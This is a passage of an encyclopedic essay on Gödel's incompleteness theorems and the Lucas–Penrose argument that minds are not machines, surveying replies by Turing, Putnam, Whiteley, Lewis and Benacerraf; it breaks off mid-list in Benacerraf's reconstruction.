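# Gödel's incompleteness theorems as an argument against machine intelligence

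## What Gödel's theorems say

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, the first theorem shows that if a fixed list of axioms is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. The second shows that such a list cannot be used to prove its own consistency.

Since the 1940s people have asked whether these results mark a difference between minds and machines. The argument is that the theorems apply to a computer because it follows fixed rules, while a human mathematician can see truths that those rules can't prove. It opposes mechanism, the thesis that some computer program could produce everything a human mind can do, or everything it can prove in mathematics. Alan Turing considered the argument in the late 1940s to refute it, the Oxford philosopher J. R.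 Lucas made it famous in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived it in books of 1989 and 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, which traces this history, reports a wide consensus that the argument fails. Critics have attacked it at different points, and the debate is hard to follow without knowing exactly what the theorems state.

### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

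A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check whether any given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. Checking a proof does not require understanding what the formulas mean.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its formulas are about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the usual logical words ("not", "and", "for all", "there is"). The number after x is written x′, so 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. PA has a few basic axioms, including x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. These two axioms prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Substituting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. By the first axiom, 0′ + 0 is 0′, so the right-hand side is 0′′.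 PA also has the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. Induction gives PA infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is an axiom.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because a system that proves even one contradiction proves every sentence. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system must be consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can prove false statements. A system is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation.

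### The first theorem

In the form it has had since 1936, when J. Barkley Rosser improved it, the first theorem runs as follows.

> Let F be a formal system that contains enough elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If F is consistent, there is a sentence in its language that F neither proves nor disproves.

The theorems require a system to contain only a little arithmetic. Peano arithmetic without induction is enough, and so is any system into which that fragment can be translated. This includes set theory, and with it practically all of ordinary mathematics.

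Each condition is needed. The set of all true statements about the natural numbers is consistent and complete, but no program could list them as axioms. An inconsistent system is trivially complete because it proves everything. Systems that don't meet the arithmetic condition can also be complete. Examples are the theory of addition without multiplication and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which has both operations. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete. That is fair for PA and set theory, but Tarski's theory is a counterexample to the general claim.

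### How the proof works

Gödel began by giving every formula and every proof a number. Any reversible coding works; today one could save a formula as a text file and read the file as one long binary number. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers, which PA can express. There is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the number of a PA proof of the formula numbered y. Because checking a proof is mechanical, PA proves either Prf(x, y) or its negation for any two particular numbers x and y. The formula Prov(y) is short for "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", which amounts to "PA proves formula number y".

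The next step produces a sentence that involves its own number. Take any formula with a blank in it, such as "x is even", and fill the blank with the number of that very formula. Let d(x) be the number of the sentence that results when one does this to formula number x. Now look at the formula "not Prov(d(x))". It has a number too, say k. Fill its blank with k, and call the resulting sentence G:

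G is the sentence "not Prov(d(k))".

But d(k) is by definition the number of the sentence that comes from filling the blank of formula k with k, and that sentence is G. So PA proves

G if and only if not Prov(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ stands for the number of G. This is the Gödel sentence of PA. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) glosses it, as most introductions do, as "This sentence is unprovable", a cousin of the liar's "This sentence is false". The gloss helps the memory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises taking it with a grain of salt. All that PA proves is that the two sides have the same truth value. Written out, G is a very long statement of arithmetic, to the effect that no number has a certain checkable property.

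Suppose PA proves G. Then some actual number codes the proof, and PA proves that it does, so PA proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But PA also proves "not Prov(⌜G⌝)" from G and the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. G is then true, because it is equivalent to the statement that PA has no proof of G.

Showing that PA also does not disprove G requires slightly more than consistency. If PA proved the negation of G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving, for each particular number, that it does not. This would be strange but not contradictory, so Gödel assumed a stronger condition that excludes it. Every sound system meets this condition. Rosser removed the need for it by using a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof". If PA is consistent, it neither proves nor disproves Rosser's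 sentence.

G is unprovable in PA, but it can be proved in other systems. If G is added to PA as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves it in one line. The enlarged system then has a new Gödel sentence of its own, and adding more axioms never ends the process as long as a program can still list them. G also differs from the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that Bischoff (2026), in *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*, gives as an example of an unprovable statement. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove that hypothesis, and they give no indication of whether it is true. G, however, can be shown to be true if PA is consistent, and the argument against machine intelligence depends on this.

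### The second theorem, and what PA can prove about G

PA can express its own consistency. Let Con(PA) be the sentence "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)", which holds exactly when PA does not prove that 0 equals 1. The second theorem states that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA), and the same goes for any consistent formal system with a little more arithmetic than the first theorem asks for. (One has to express consistency in the natural way. With an artificial definition of "provable" that Rosser used, a system can prove something that looks like its own consistency.)

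The proof of this theorem contains the fact on which the whole debate about minds and machines turns. The reasoning that leads from the consistency of PA to G is elementary. It deals with finite strings of symbols, hence with numbers, and PA can carry it out. So PA itself proves

if Con(PA), then G.

Gödel noted this in 1931 for the system he was studying in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions*, and Detlefsen (1998) treats it as the essential part of the proof in *Gödel's theorems*. The remaining step is short. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

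A mathematician who reasons "PA is consistent, therefore G is true" has no advantage over PA in making that inference, because PA itself proves that Con(PA) implies G. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the premise, Con(PA). PA also proves the converse, that G implies Con(PA), so asserting G is exactly as strong a commitment as asserting that PA is consistent, and anyone who asserts G needs a reason to believe that PA is consistent.

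There are good reasons to believe that PA is consistent. Its axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers, and true axioms do not lead to contradictions. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. Set theory also proves it, because its axioms supply an infinite set in which all the axioms of PA hold, as Aaronson explains in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*. A machine can prove it too, since a program that lists the theorems of set theory will eventually print Con(PA) and G. If set theory is consistent, the program will never print a statement of set theory's own consistency. To prove that set theory is consistent, set theorists add axioms asserting that still larger infinities exist. The assumptions become harder to justify with each stronger system, and the new system cannot prove its own consistency either.

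A consistent theory can still prove false statements. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but the new theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. Aaronson calls it a "self-hating theory", and Gödel mentioned in passing in 1931 that consistent systems of this kind exist.

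### Turing machines and the halting problem

The definition of a formal system uses the word "program", which nobody had defined exactly in 1931. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) gave an exact definition by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step it reads one square. The symbol there and the current state determine what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. A computable function is one that some such machine, or equivalently some program, can calculate given unlimited time and tape. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's output.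 Gödel and Alonzo Church had proposed other definitions, which turned out to cover the same functions. Logicians could now state incompleteness for formal systems in general, whereas Gödel's paper had dealt with one system and its extensions.

Turing's main tool was the diagonal argument, a construction that goes through a list of items and builds something that differs from each of them in at least one place. Imagine a list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, one to a row. Take the first figure of the first row, the second figure of the second row and so on, and swap every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. The new sequence differs from the hundredth row at the hundredth place, and likewise for every other row, so it is nowhere on the list. Turing applied this to the sequences that machines can print. It might seem to yield a computable sequence missing from the list of all computable sequences,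 which is absurd. The way out is that a program could compute the new sequence only if it could tell which machines go on printing figures for ever and which get stuck, and Turing proved that no program can do this for all machines. (Filling the blank in a formula with its own number, as in the construction of G, is the same trick.)

Textbooks usually present a close relative of his result, the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If some program H always gave the right answer, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program Q and uses H to find out whether Q halts when its input is its own text. If Q halts, D goes into an endless loop; if Q runs for ever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

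Aaronson's post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives a short proof of a version of incompleteness. Suppose F is a sound and complete formal system that can express statements about programs. We could then find out whether a program M halts by searching through all possible proofs in F until we found a proof of "M halts" or of "M never halts". The search would end because F is complete, and the answer would be right because F is sound. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so F cannot exist. If a system of this kind is sound but incomplete, it can still prove that M halts whenever M does, by writing out the run step by step. The truths about halting that it cannot prove therefore all have the form "M never halts".

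This derivation assumes that F is sound, but Gödel's theorem in Rosser's form assumes only that F is consistent. Amit Sahai sketched a fix in a comment under Aaronson's post. Let R be a program that searches the proofs of F in order. If R finds a proof that R halts, it goes into an endless loop, and if it finds a proof that R never halts, it halts. Either proof would make F inconsistent, because F could also prove the opposite by tracing R's run up to that point. So if F is consistent, R searches forever and F cannot prove that it does. As with G, anyone who knows that F is consistent can conclude that "R never halts" is true.

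### Language models and the four-step argument

The machines that people now argue about, such as language models, are learned reasoners. Their answers come from training on data and not from fixed axioms and rules. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It takes in a text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is finished. In training, an automatic procedure first adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts a huge body of existing text. Further rounds then favour answers that people rate highly or that a checker can confirm. Many models write out pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some can run other programs,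 such as a proof checker. A Turing machine with a supply of random digits could do all of this. But the basic procedure does not require a sentence to have a proof before it appears in the answer, and two runs on the same question may contradict each other.

The arguments against machine minds go back to a time before such systems, and they share a form in four steps.

1. A machine that does mathematics amounts to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce.
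2. If that system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that this Gödel sentence is true.
4. So the human mathematician is not that machine.

The argument does not depend on which machine one starts with, so proponents conclude that no machine equals the human mind. Lucas wrote that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic, there is a formula it cannot produce as true "but which we can see to be true".

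Step 2 is Gödel's theorem. The core of step 1 is sound, because a program can list every sentence that a given program would ever print, and that list can serve as the axioms of a formal system. This doesn't establish that the system would be consistent, or that it would reveal anything about how a learned reasoner arrives at its answers. The standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows the human only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a system like PA can prove this conditional too.

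## Lucas's argument and the question of human consistency

Turing knew the argument more than a decade before Lucas published it, and he thought its users held machines to a standard that no mathematician meets. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). No program can settle every mathematical question correctly, so a machine that never errs must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician who is stuck looks for a new method. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, that nobody counts these against them, and that machines deserve the same allowance.

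Turing (1950) returned to the matter in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he used the name "the mathematical objection" for the argument that any particular machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. He replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He granted that we feel superior when a machine answers wrongly, and that the feeling is genuine, but he gave it little weight because people often give wrong answers too. He added that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines", because another machine may correctly answer the question that the first one got wrong.

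If people regularly make mistakes, Gödel's theorem may not apply to them in the way the argument against machine intelligence requires. And if a person can outdo only one machine at a time, it is not obvious that this shows anything about machines in general.

### Lucas's argument of 1961

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, began from the premise that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. Because a machine has finitely many parts, it has a definite number of built-in assumptions and can perform a definite number of types of operation. If the assumptions are written as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, every run of the machine becomes a proof, and the sentences it can "produce as being true" are the theorems of the system. Lucas also built consistency into his description of a machine. He allowed it a source of randomness, such as the decay of radium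 atoms, provided that it only chose between operations that would not lead to inconsistency. The machine might pick at random which theorem of Euclid to prove, but it could not "prove" something false.

Lucas's next premise was that a machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, since minds can. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to it. His last premise was that any rational being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. He called this sentence "the Achilles' heel of the cybernetical machine". He admitted that the ability machines lack is trivial and that they may outdo people in nearly everything else. But he was arguing that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better, and one difference is enough to show that.

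Lucas wrongly wrote that a consistent system proves nothing false. Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, yet it proves a falsehood. The error doesn't affect the argument here, because a consistent system can prove a sentence of the Gödel sentence's form only if that sentence is true. If a Gödel sentence were false, some number would have the checkable property that the sentence rules out. The system could verify this by calculation, so if it had also proved the Gödel sentence, it would contradict itself.

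Lucas made a more awkward concession near the end of the paper. Turing had compared minds to a nuclear pile, in which little happens below a critical size, and had suggested that a complex enough machine might begin to have ideas of its own. Lucas agreed that this could happen, but said that if such a construction got the Gödel question right, it would have ceased to be a machine, "no matter how it was constructed". Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, remarks that the dispute then becomes partly one about words. To keep the dispute real, one has to define a machine in advance as anything whose output some program could generate, and keep to that definition however clever the output looks.

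### A schema for refuting one machine at a time

Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the reprint of his 1990 talk, described his argument as a schema for constructing disproofs, whereas many critics read him as claiming a general power that no machine has. In this schema, the mechanist first names a particular machine as the equivalent of a particular mind, and Lucas replies with that machine's Gödel sentence. If the mechanist improves the machine, Lucas produces the Gödel sentence of the improved version.

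Lucas's reply to any one machine the mechanist proposes is a "hard negative argument", which the mechanist must accept by his own standards. Lucas called the further claim that some such reply will always be available a "hand-waving positive argument", addressed to reasonable people who have got the hang of the method. This approach answers Turing's remark about triumphing over all machines at once, because mechanism requires a single machine that can do everything the mind can do, and Lucas needs to defeat only whichever one the mechanist names.

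The change of form shifts some of the burden onto the mechanist, but each of Lucas's replies still requires him to know that the relevant Gödel sentence is true.

### Does anyone see more than the conditional?

Hilary Putnam raised this difficulty when Lucas first put the argument to him, and published it in 1960. A machine M with Gödel sentence G(M) and consistency sentence Con(M) can, like PA, prove that Con(M) implies G(M). A person can prove this no better than M can, so the person can outdo M only by knowing Con(M). Putnam's objection, as Lucas puts it, is that Lucas moved from "I can see that if M is consistent then G(M)" to "if M is consistent, then I can see that G(M)".

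When M is Peano arithmetic, there are good independent reasons to believe that it is consistent. But Lucas's argument concerns a machine that supposedly matches everything a person can prove, including whatever the person would use to argue for consistency. If I am such a machine and I am consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem I cannot prove Con(M). Lucas saw this in 1961 and answered that the restriction applies only to a mind that is a machine, while another kind of mind may go outside any formal system to give informal reasons for its own consistency. That may be so, but he cannot assume it in an argument that minds are not machines.

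In a 1994 review, Putnam distinguished between believing, in the ordinary sense, that mathematicians' methods do not lead to contradictions and recognising as true the enormous arithmetical sentence that formalising those methods would produce. In *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, Lucas (2003) denied having confused the two. He said he had argued that they are connected, because a machine whose formal system is inconsistent would be a hopeless model of a mind.

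Lucas's main answer was that the mechanist proposes the machine and so has to vouch for its consistency. Lucas compared the procedure to a pair of university examinations. In the first, the mechanist has to say whether the machine is consistent, and if he will not, it fails. If he vouches for it, Lucas has the premise he was missing and can assert the machine's Gödel sentence. The machine cannot, so it fails the second examination. In a shorter version, Lucas asks only whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent. If he says no, there is something the machine cannot prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

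The shorter version is logically correct, but it depends on the mechanist saying whether the machine is consistent, which the mechanist may not know. Hao Wang objected that no procedure decides in every case whether a system with arithmetic is consistent. Krajewski proves the slightly stronger result that no program can list all and only the consistent machines. Lucas replied that we can still sometimes tell, as Gentzen did for PA, and that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer "has not done his home-work properly". This reply works well in a debate, but mechanism is a thesis about what exists, so a program could match a human mind even if nobody could vouch for its consistency.

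The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Lucas has the information that M is consistent and M lacks it. M can already prove that if it is consistent, then G(M) holds, so with its consistency as an extra premise it would derive G(M) in a few lines. The reasoning from the mechanist's "yes" or "no" to the verdict is so mechanical that, as Krajewski points out, a program could conduct the examination.

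### Are we inconsistent?

Putnam made a stronger suggestion, also in conversation, that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones. In classical logic, an inconsistent machine can prove everything, even its own Gödel sentence (which is then false), so Lucas has no unprovable sentence to point to.

Lucas accepted that everyone contradicts themselves now and then. He wrote that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", comparable to a machine's malfunctions rather than its program. His evidence was that we give up one side of a contradiction when someone points it out, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on affirming both.

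This seems right as a description of how people treat contradictions. But Gödel's theorem applies to a definite set of sentences, so Lucas has to specify one. If the set is everything a person ever asserts, it includes the mistakes and is almost certainly inconsistent. If it is everything the person would still assert after all corrections, then a self-correcting program should also be judged by what it asserts after all its corrections. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed such a machine. It would adopt unproved statements like Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as provisional axioms, and drop them if they led to contradictions. Lucas thought that Gödel's method would work on this machine like any other, because it follows rules when it adopts and drops axioms. But the theorem requires axioms that a program can list, and the statements that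 a self-correcting program never withdraws may not be listable, because the program never establishes that a statement is safe from later withdrawal. Putnam wrote in 1995 that the theorem does not apply to programs that revise their conclusions. Such a program can eventually settle every sentence of arithmetic without contradiction, though some of its final answers will be false.

Lucas next replied that an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all, whereas people are selective about what they assert. People who notice a conflict among their beliefs don't conclude that 2 + 2 = 5.

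The principle behind this follows in two steps. Suppose a system has proved both A and not-A. From A it gets "A or B", for any B. From "A or B" and not-A it gets B. A machine that can apply both steps without restriction can therefore print every sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that a machine might instead use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Such a logic usually gives up the second step. This is a plausible picture of ordinary belief, since people hold conflicting opinions about politics or their relatives for decades and still draw sensible conclusions from each. It is less plausible for mathematics, where people routinely rule out one of two cases and conclude the other. So Lucas's reply has some force in mathematics, where his argument needs it, but it shows only that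 mathematicians do not behave like a machine that has found a contradiction and is deriving arbitrary sentences from it.

Lucas considered machines that are inconsistent but prevent the damage, for example with a rule that rejects the longer proof whenever the machine has proofs of both p and not-p. He thought this disreputable. Someone who accepts a form of argument until it leads to trouble, and then rejects it for no other reason, is guilty of special pleading, and we would not call such a person consistent. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that people don't work in some such way. If the underlying axioms happened to be consistent, the rule would never be applied, so an outside observer could not detect it. A machine with this rule can even prove that it never accepts both a sentence and its negation, because the rule always rejects one of the two proofs. Gödel's second theorem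 does not cover this artificial kind of consistency statement, and proving it gives no assurance that the axioms themselves are consistent.

The remaining possibility is a contradiction so remote that nobody has found it. Gottlob Frege's system of logic looked like common sense until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it in 1902, and the logician George Boolos suggested that we do not know that today's set theory is in any better position. A machine with a contradiction this deep would be as selective as any mathematician for as long as anyone watched it. By 1990 Lucas had conceded that against this view "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He argued instead that the mechanist, who offers arguments and appeals to the success of science, undermines his own trust in argument if the only machines we could be are inconsistent ones.

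This goes too far. People still trusted long division after Frege's system was found to be inconsistent. Krajewski compares a hidden inconsistency to a bug in a large program that works well in all its regular uses. Someone can have excellent reasons for the arguments he actually gives even if he thinks the principles he would accept if pressed may contain a contradiction. Krajewski agrees with Lucas that it is very implausible that we are hopelessly inconsistent, but he does not think anyone can know that we are not with the certainty Lucas's argument requires.

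Lucas's deepest reply is that we have to take our consistency for granted to think at all. In *This Gödel is killing me*, his 1976 response to the philosopher Anthony Hutton, Lucas (2003) gave this assumption the same standing as the beliefs that other minds exist and that the future will be like the past. We cannot prove such things, but we can properly claim to know them, because knowledge does not require infallibility. A person who has looked up a train in the timetable knows when it leaves, even though it might have been derailed on the way to the station.

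This is a good answer to Hutton, who had argued that there is always some probability that we are inconsistent. But, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, having to assume that we are consistent does not make us so. The assumption is also riskier than the one about the train. Suppose that I am a machine that reasons by ordinary logic and accepts basic arithmetic, and that I add to my assertions the arithmetical sentence stating that everything I assert, this sentence included, is consistent. By the second theorem, adding that sentence makes me inconsistent, however good my reasons for it. So Lucas is entitled to a working confidence in his own consistency, but he can turn it into knowledge of his own Gödel sentence only if he is not a machine.

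Lucas took some comfort from his critics' failure to agree on where he had gone wrong. Some grant that we are consistent but deny that we can establish it, while others think we may not be consistent at all. The argument fails on either supposition, so rejecting it does not require choosing between them.

### The Whiteley sentence

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas within a year. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, did not defend mechanism. He objected to settling the question by what looked to him like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", and offered a trick of the same kind:

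> Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" and it is true, he is inconsistent. If it is false, he can consistently assert it, but he would then be consistently asserting a falsehood about what he can consistently assert, which is hard to make sense of. It therefore seems that Lucas cannot assert the sentence if he is consistent, and that the sentence is true. Other people can assert it without difficulty, and so can a machine.

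Whiteley's sentence resembles a Gödel sentence but does not prove that Lucas has one. The Gödel sentence G is a statement about numbers, and its meaning is as definite as that of any equation. Whiteley's English sentence relies on the notion of what a person can consistently assert, which nobody has defined well enough to avoid the problems of the liar paradox. Translating it into arithmetic would require a complete specification of what Lucas can assert, and Lucas and the mechanist disagree about whether such a specification exists.

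Whiteley's sentence does weaken the inference that a mind differs in kind from a machine because it can assert a truth the machine can't prove. Lucas could reply, as he did to other critics, that he was only showing a difference and never claimed to be superior to machines in all respects. But by the same test Lucas differs from Whiteley, who can assert the sentence, and this hardly shows that the two philosophers have minds of different kinds. Two machines can also differ in this way, because one may be able to prove the other's Gödel sentence. Lucas is in much the same position towards Whiteley's sentence as PA is towards G. He can work out that the sentence is true if he is consistent, but he can't assert it without that condition.

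### Adding the Gödel sentence as an axiom

An engineer can add a machine's missing Gödel sentence to it, but the enlarged machine then has a new one. Repeating the step extends a starting system F₀ to F₁, F₂ and so on, each with the Gödel sentence of the one before as an extra axiom. In 1961 Lucas considered giving the machine all of these sentences at once, through a "Gödelizing operator" that keeps constructing the next one. The resulting system contains F₀, F₁, F₂ and all the rest, and logicians label it with the first infinite ordinal, ω. (Ordinals number the positions in a sequence, and they continue past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2, ... come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and beyond.) A program can still list the axioms of this system, so the system too has a Gödel sentence, and adding that sentence gives the system labeled ω + 1.

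The statistician I. J. Good described the situation as a game of one-upmanship in which the human's victories are hollow, since a second computer could print each winning sentence just as well. In *Human and Machine Logic*, Lucas (2003) agreed that such a game would end in a draw, but said that he was playing a matching game instead. In that game, the second computer is irrelevant unless the mechanist claims that it is the one that equals the human, in which case Lucas would produce its Gödel sentence too.

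Judson Webb made a stronger version of this objection in 1980. Lucas is confident that he can always find the Gödel sentence because Gödel gave an explicit method for constructing it. If that method is definite enough to rely on, a machine can follow it too, and if it isn't, we have no reason to believe that Lucas can always succeed.

Krajewski turns this dilemma into a theorem, building on work by Wang, Webb and G. Lee Bowie. Let M₁, M₂, M₃, … be a list of all programs. Suppose a method that a program could carry out gives, for every consistent machine Mₙ, an arithmetical sentence that Mₙ does not produce. Then the method's answers, taken together, are inconsistent. These answers need not be Gödel sentences, or even true. A program can list all of them, so they are the output of some machine Mₖ. If they were consistent, the method would have to give a sentence that Mₖ does not produce. But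 that sentence would be one of the method's answers, all of which Mₖ produces.

Lucas's strategy fails in practice because no method can separate the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones. At some point in the list, he will answer an inconsistent machine with its Gödel sentence, which is false.

Lucas can avoid the theorem by refusing to fix a method. He did so in the 1996 talk, and used the ordinals to explain why. Continuing the series of systems requires names for larger and larger ordinals, and Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can name all the ordinals required. Douglas Hofstadter had taken this to mean that people, too, eventually run out of names. Lucas concluded instead that when the standard names are used up, we invent new ones through ingenuity rather than by rule. He also thought the problem was the mechanist's, who has to design the bigger machine,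 while the mind need only take one more step.

The single step is easy if one knows how the machine was built. If F is sound, then so is F with its Gödel sentence added, and someone who built the series up from PA has as much reason to trust the later systems as the earlier ones. But the mechanist may hand over a program without saying how it was built, and Lucas then has to work out whether it belongs to a trustworthy series. Turing had studied such series in the 1930s, and he said that recognising a correct name for an ordinal takes intuition. Whether human intuition is better at this than every program is an open question. Lucas set out to answer that question, so he can't assume that the answer is yes.

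### Lewis's two objections

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most careful account of what Lucas would need. In *Lucas against Mechanism*, a paper from 1969, Lewis (2003) began by granting that the critics had missed that Lucas relies on a good rule of inference. Given a set of sentences that is the output of some machine, the rule lets us infer the sentence expressing that this output is consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, since a set of truths is always consistent. Lewis used the name "Lucas arithmetic" for everything that follows from the Peano axioms by ordinary logic together with this rule. We have as much reason to believe its theorems as those of Peano arithmetic.

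No machine's output is exactly Lucas arithmetic. If it were, then by the rule the output would include its own consistency sentence, and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. So if Lucas can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he is not a machine.

Lucas would have to recognise the theorems of Lucas arithmetic, which is much harder than recognising those of PA, where a program can check any proof. The new rule may take infinitely many premises, so some proofs in Lucas arithmetic are infinitely long, and nobody can write them out or find them by a finite search. Even in a finite proof, checking that the rule has been applied correctly requires determining whether a given set of sentences is the output of a given machine, and a general method for that would solve the halting problem. If Lucas had this ability, Lewis wrote, he could "beat the steam drill", but he has given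 us no reason to think that he does. He can go beyond PA and still be a machine, as long as there are some theorems of Lucas arithmetic that he cannot recognise.

In his 1970 reply, *Lucas against Mechanism*, Lucas (2003) said that he did not need the whole of Lucas arithmetic, only one theorem for each machine. That would be enough if he could always find the right theorem. But suppose the theorems he can recognise are exactly the output of some machine M. The theorem he needs against M is the sentence expressing M's consistency, which belongs to Lucas arithmetic but, by supposition, is not among those he can recognise. He would therefore fail against M, though not against any other machine.

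Lucas had complained that his critics neglected the role of the mechanist, who speaks first. Lewis (1979), in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, took up this complaint and found a new difficulty. If Lucas produces a Gödel sentence only when somebody accuses him of being machine M, then what he asserts depends on the accusation, just as a machine's output can depend on its input. So one has to distinguish what M asserts without being accused from what it asserts after hearing "You are M".

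Suppose that the accusation is true, and that Lucas responds with a sentence expressing M's consistency. If the sentence refers to M's output before the accusation, it is true, provided that ordinary arithmetic is, but M can produce it too, because it concerns an earlier and smaller output than the one it now belongs to. If it refers to M's output after the accusation, that output includes the sentence itself, so Lucas could not know that the output is consistent without already knowing that the sentence is true. If he is M, the sentence is false. Either way, he does not refute the accusation. Lewis left open whether Lucas is a machine of either sort or no machine at all.

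The objection is strong because it assumes nearly everything Lucas asks for: a sound arithmetic, unlimited powers of calculation, and an opponent who states exactly which machine he has in mind. A machine that behaves as Lucas does is also easy to imagine. It accepts PA, receives a program as input, and prints the consistency sentence for what that program would have produced without any input. If it is given its own program, it responds in the same way, and the sentence it prints is true.

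### Minds with unlimited time

Both the machines and the mind in this dispute are idealized. Turing machines have unlimited memory and never break down, and the mind that Lucas compares with them never dies or loses patience. David Boyer objected in 1983 that a real person's lifetime output is finite, so after Lucas's death someone could write a program that exactly reproduces everything he ever said.

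Lucas replied that a machine reproducing the finite record of his life would be a film of it, not a copy of him. "When I am dead it will be easy to outwit me", he wrote. The machine has to match a living person, who has not yet done all that he will do and could do many different things. Lucas was surely right, because any finite list of outputs fits countless different programs, and we learn nothing about minds from a thesis that every finite record satisfies. Mechanists also allow unlimited time when they define what a program can compute.

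Other critics pointed out that a machine equivalent to a human mind would be so complicated that nobody could calculate its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered, following a suggestion by Michael Dummett, that the world's mathematicians could help him, and later added that computers could too. Paul Benacerraf concluded from this complexity that we might be machines without being able to find out which. Another objection was that few people can follow Gödel's theorem. Lucas replied that mechanism is a claim about all minds, so a single counterexample, such as one person trained in logic, would refute it.

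His defence of idealisation works against Boyer, but it brings back the question of consistency. Idealising a machine means keeping its program the same and giving it more tape and more time. We have no such program for a person, so we have to decide which features of the actual Lucas belong to the ideal one. His mortality and limited memory are easy to leave out, but his mistakes are harder. If the ideal Lucas keeps them, then with unlimited time he will sooner or later contradict himself about arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem no longer separates him from a machine. If he loses them, his consistency is a stipulation about an imaginary being, and the actual Lucas would still need a reason to think that it describes a mind like his.

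## Could anyone know which machine they are?

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf examined how much of Lucas's argument holds once all its assumptions are stated. He began his paper, *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (reprinted as Benacerraf 2003), by warning that Gödel's theorems have no philosophical consequences without an added philosophical premise. He added that the theorems usually refute a combination of views, and that people then claim the refuted view is whichever one they already disliked.

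His reconstruction is in the first person. Let S be everything I can prove, in a sense of "prove" in which nothing false is provable. Then S is consistent, because truths never contradict each other. I have just proved this, so the statement that S is consistent itself belongs to S. The second incompleteness theorem does not forbid this, since it applies to formal systems and nobody has yet said that S is one. Now suppose there is a machine W, specified by its program, that meets three conditions:

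1. I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
2. I can prove that everything W produces follows from things I can prove.
3. W produces everything I can prove, along with whatever follows from it.

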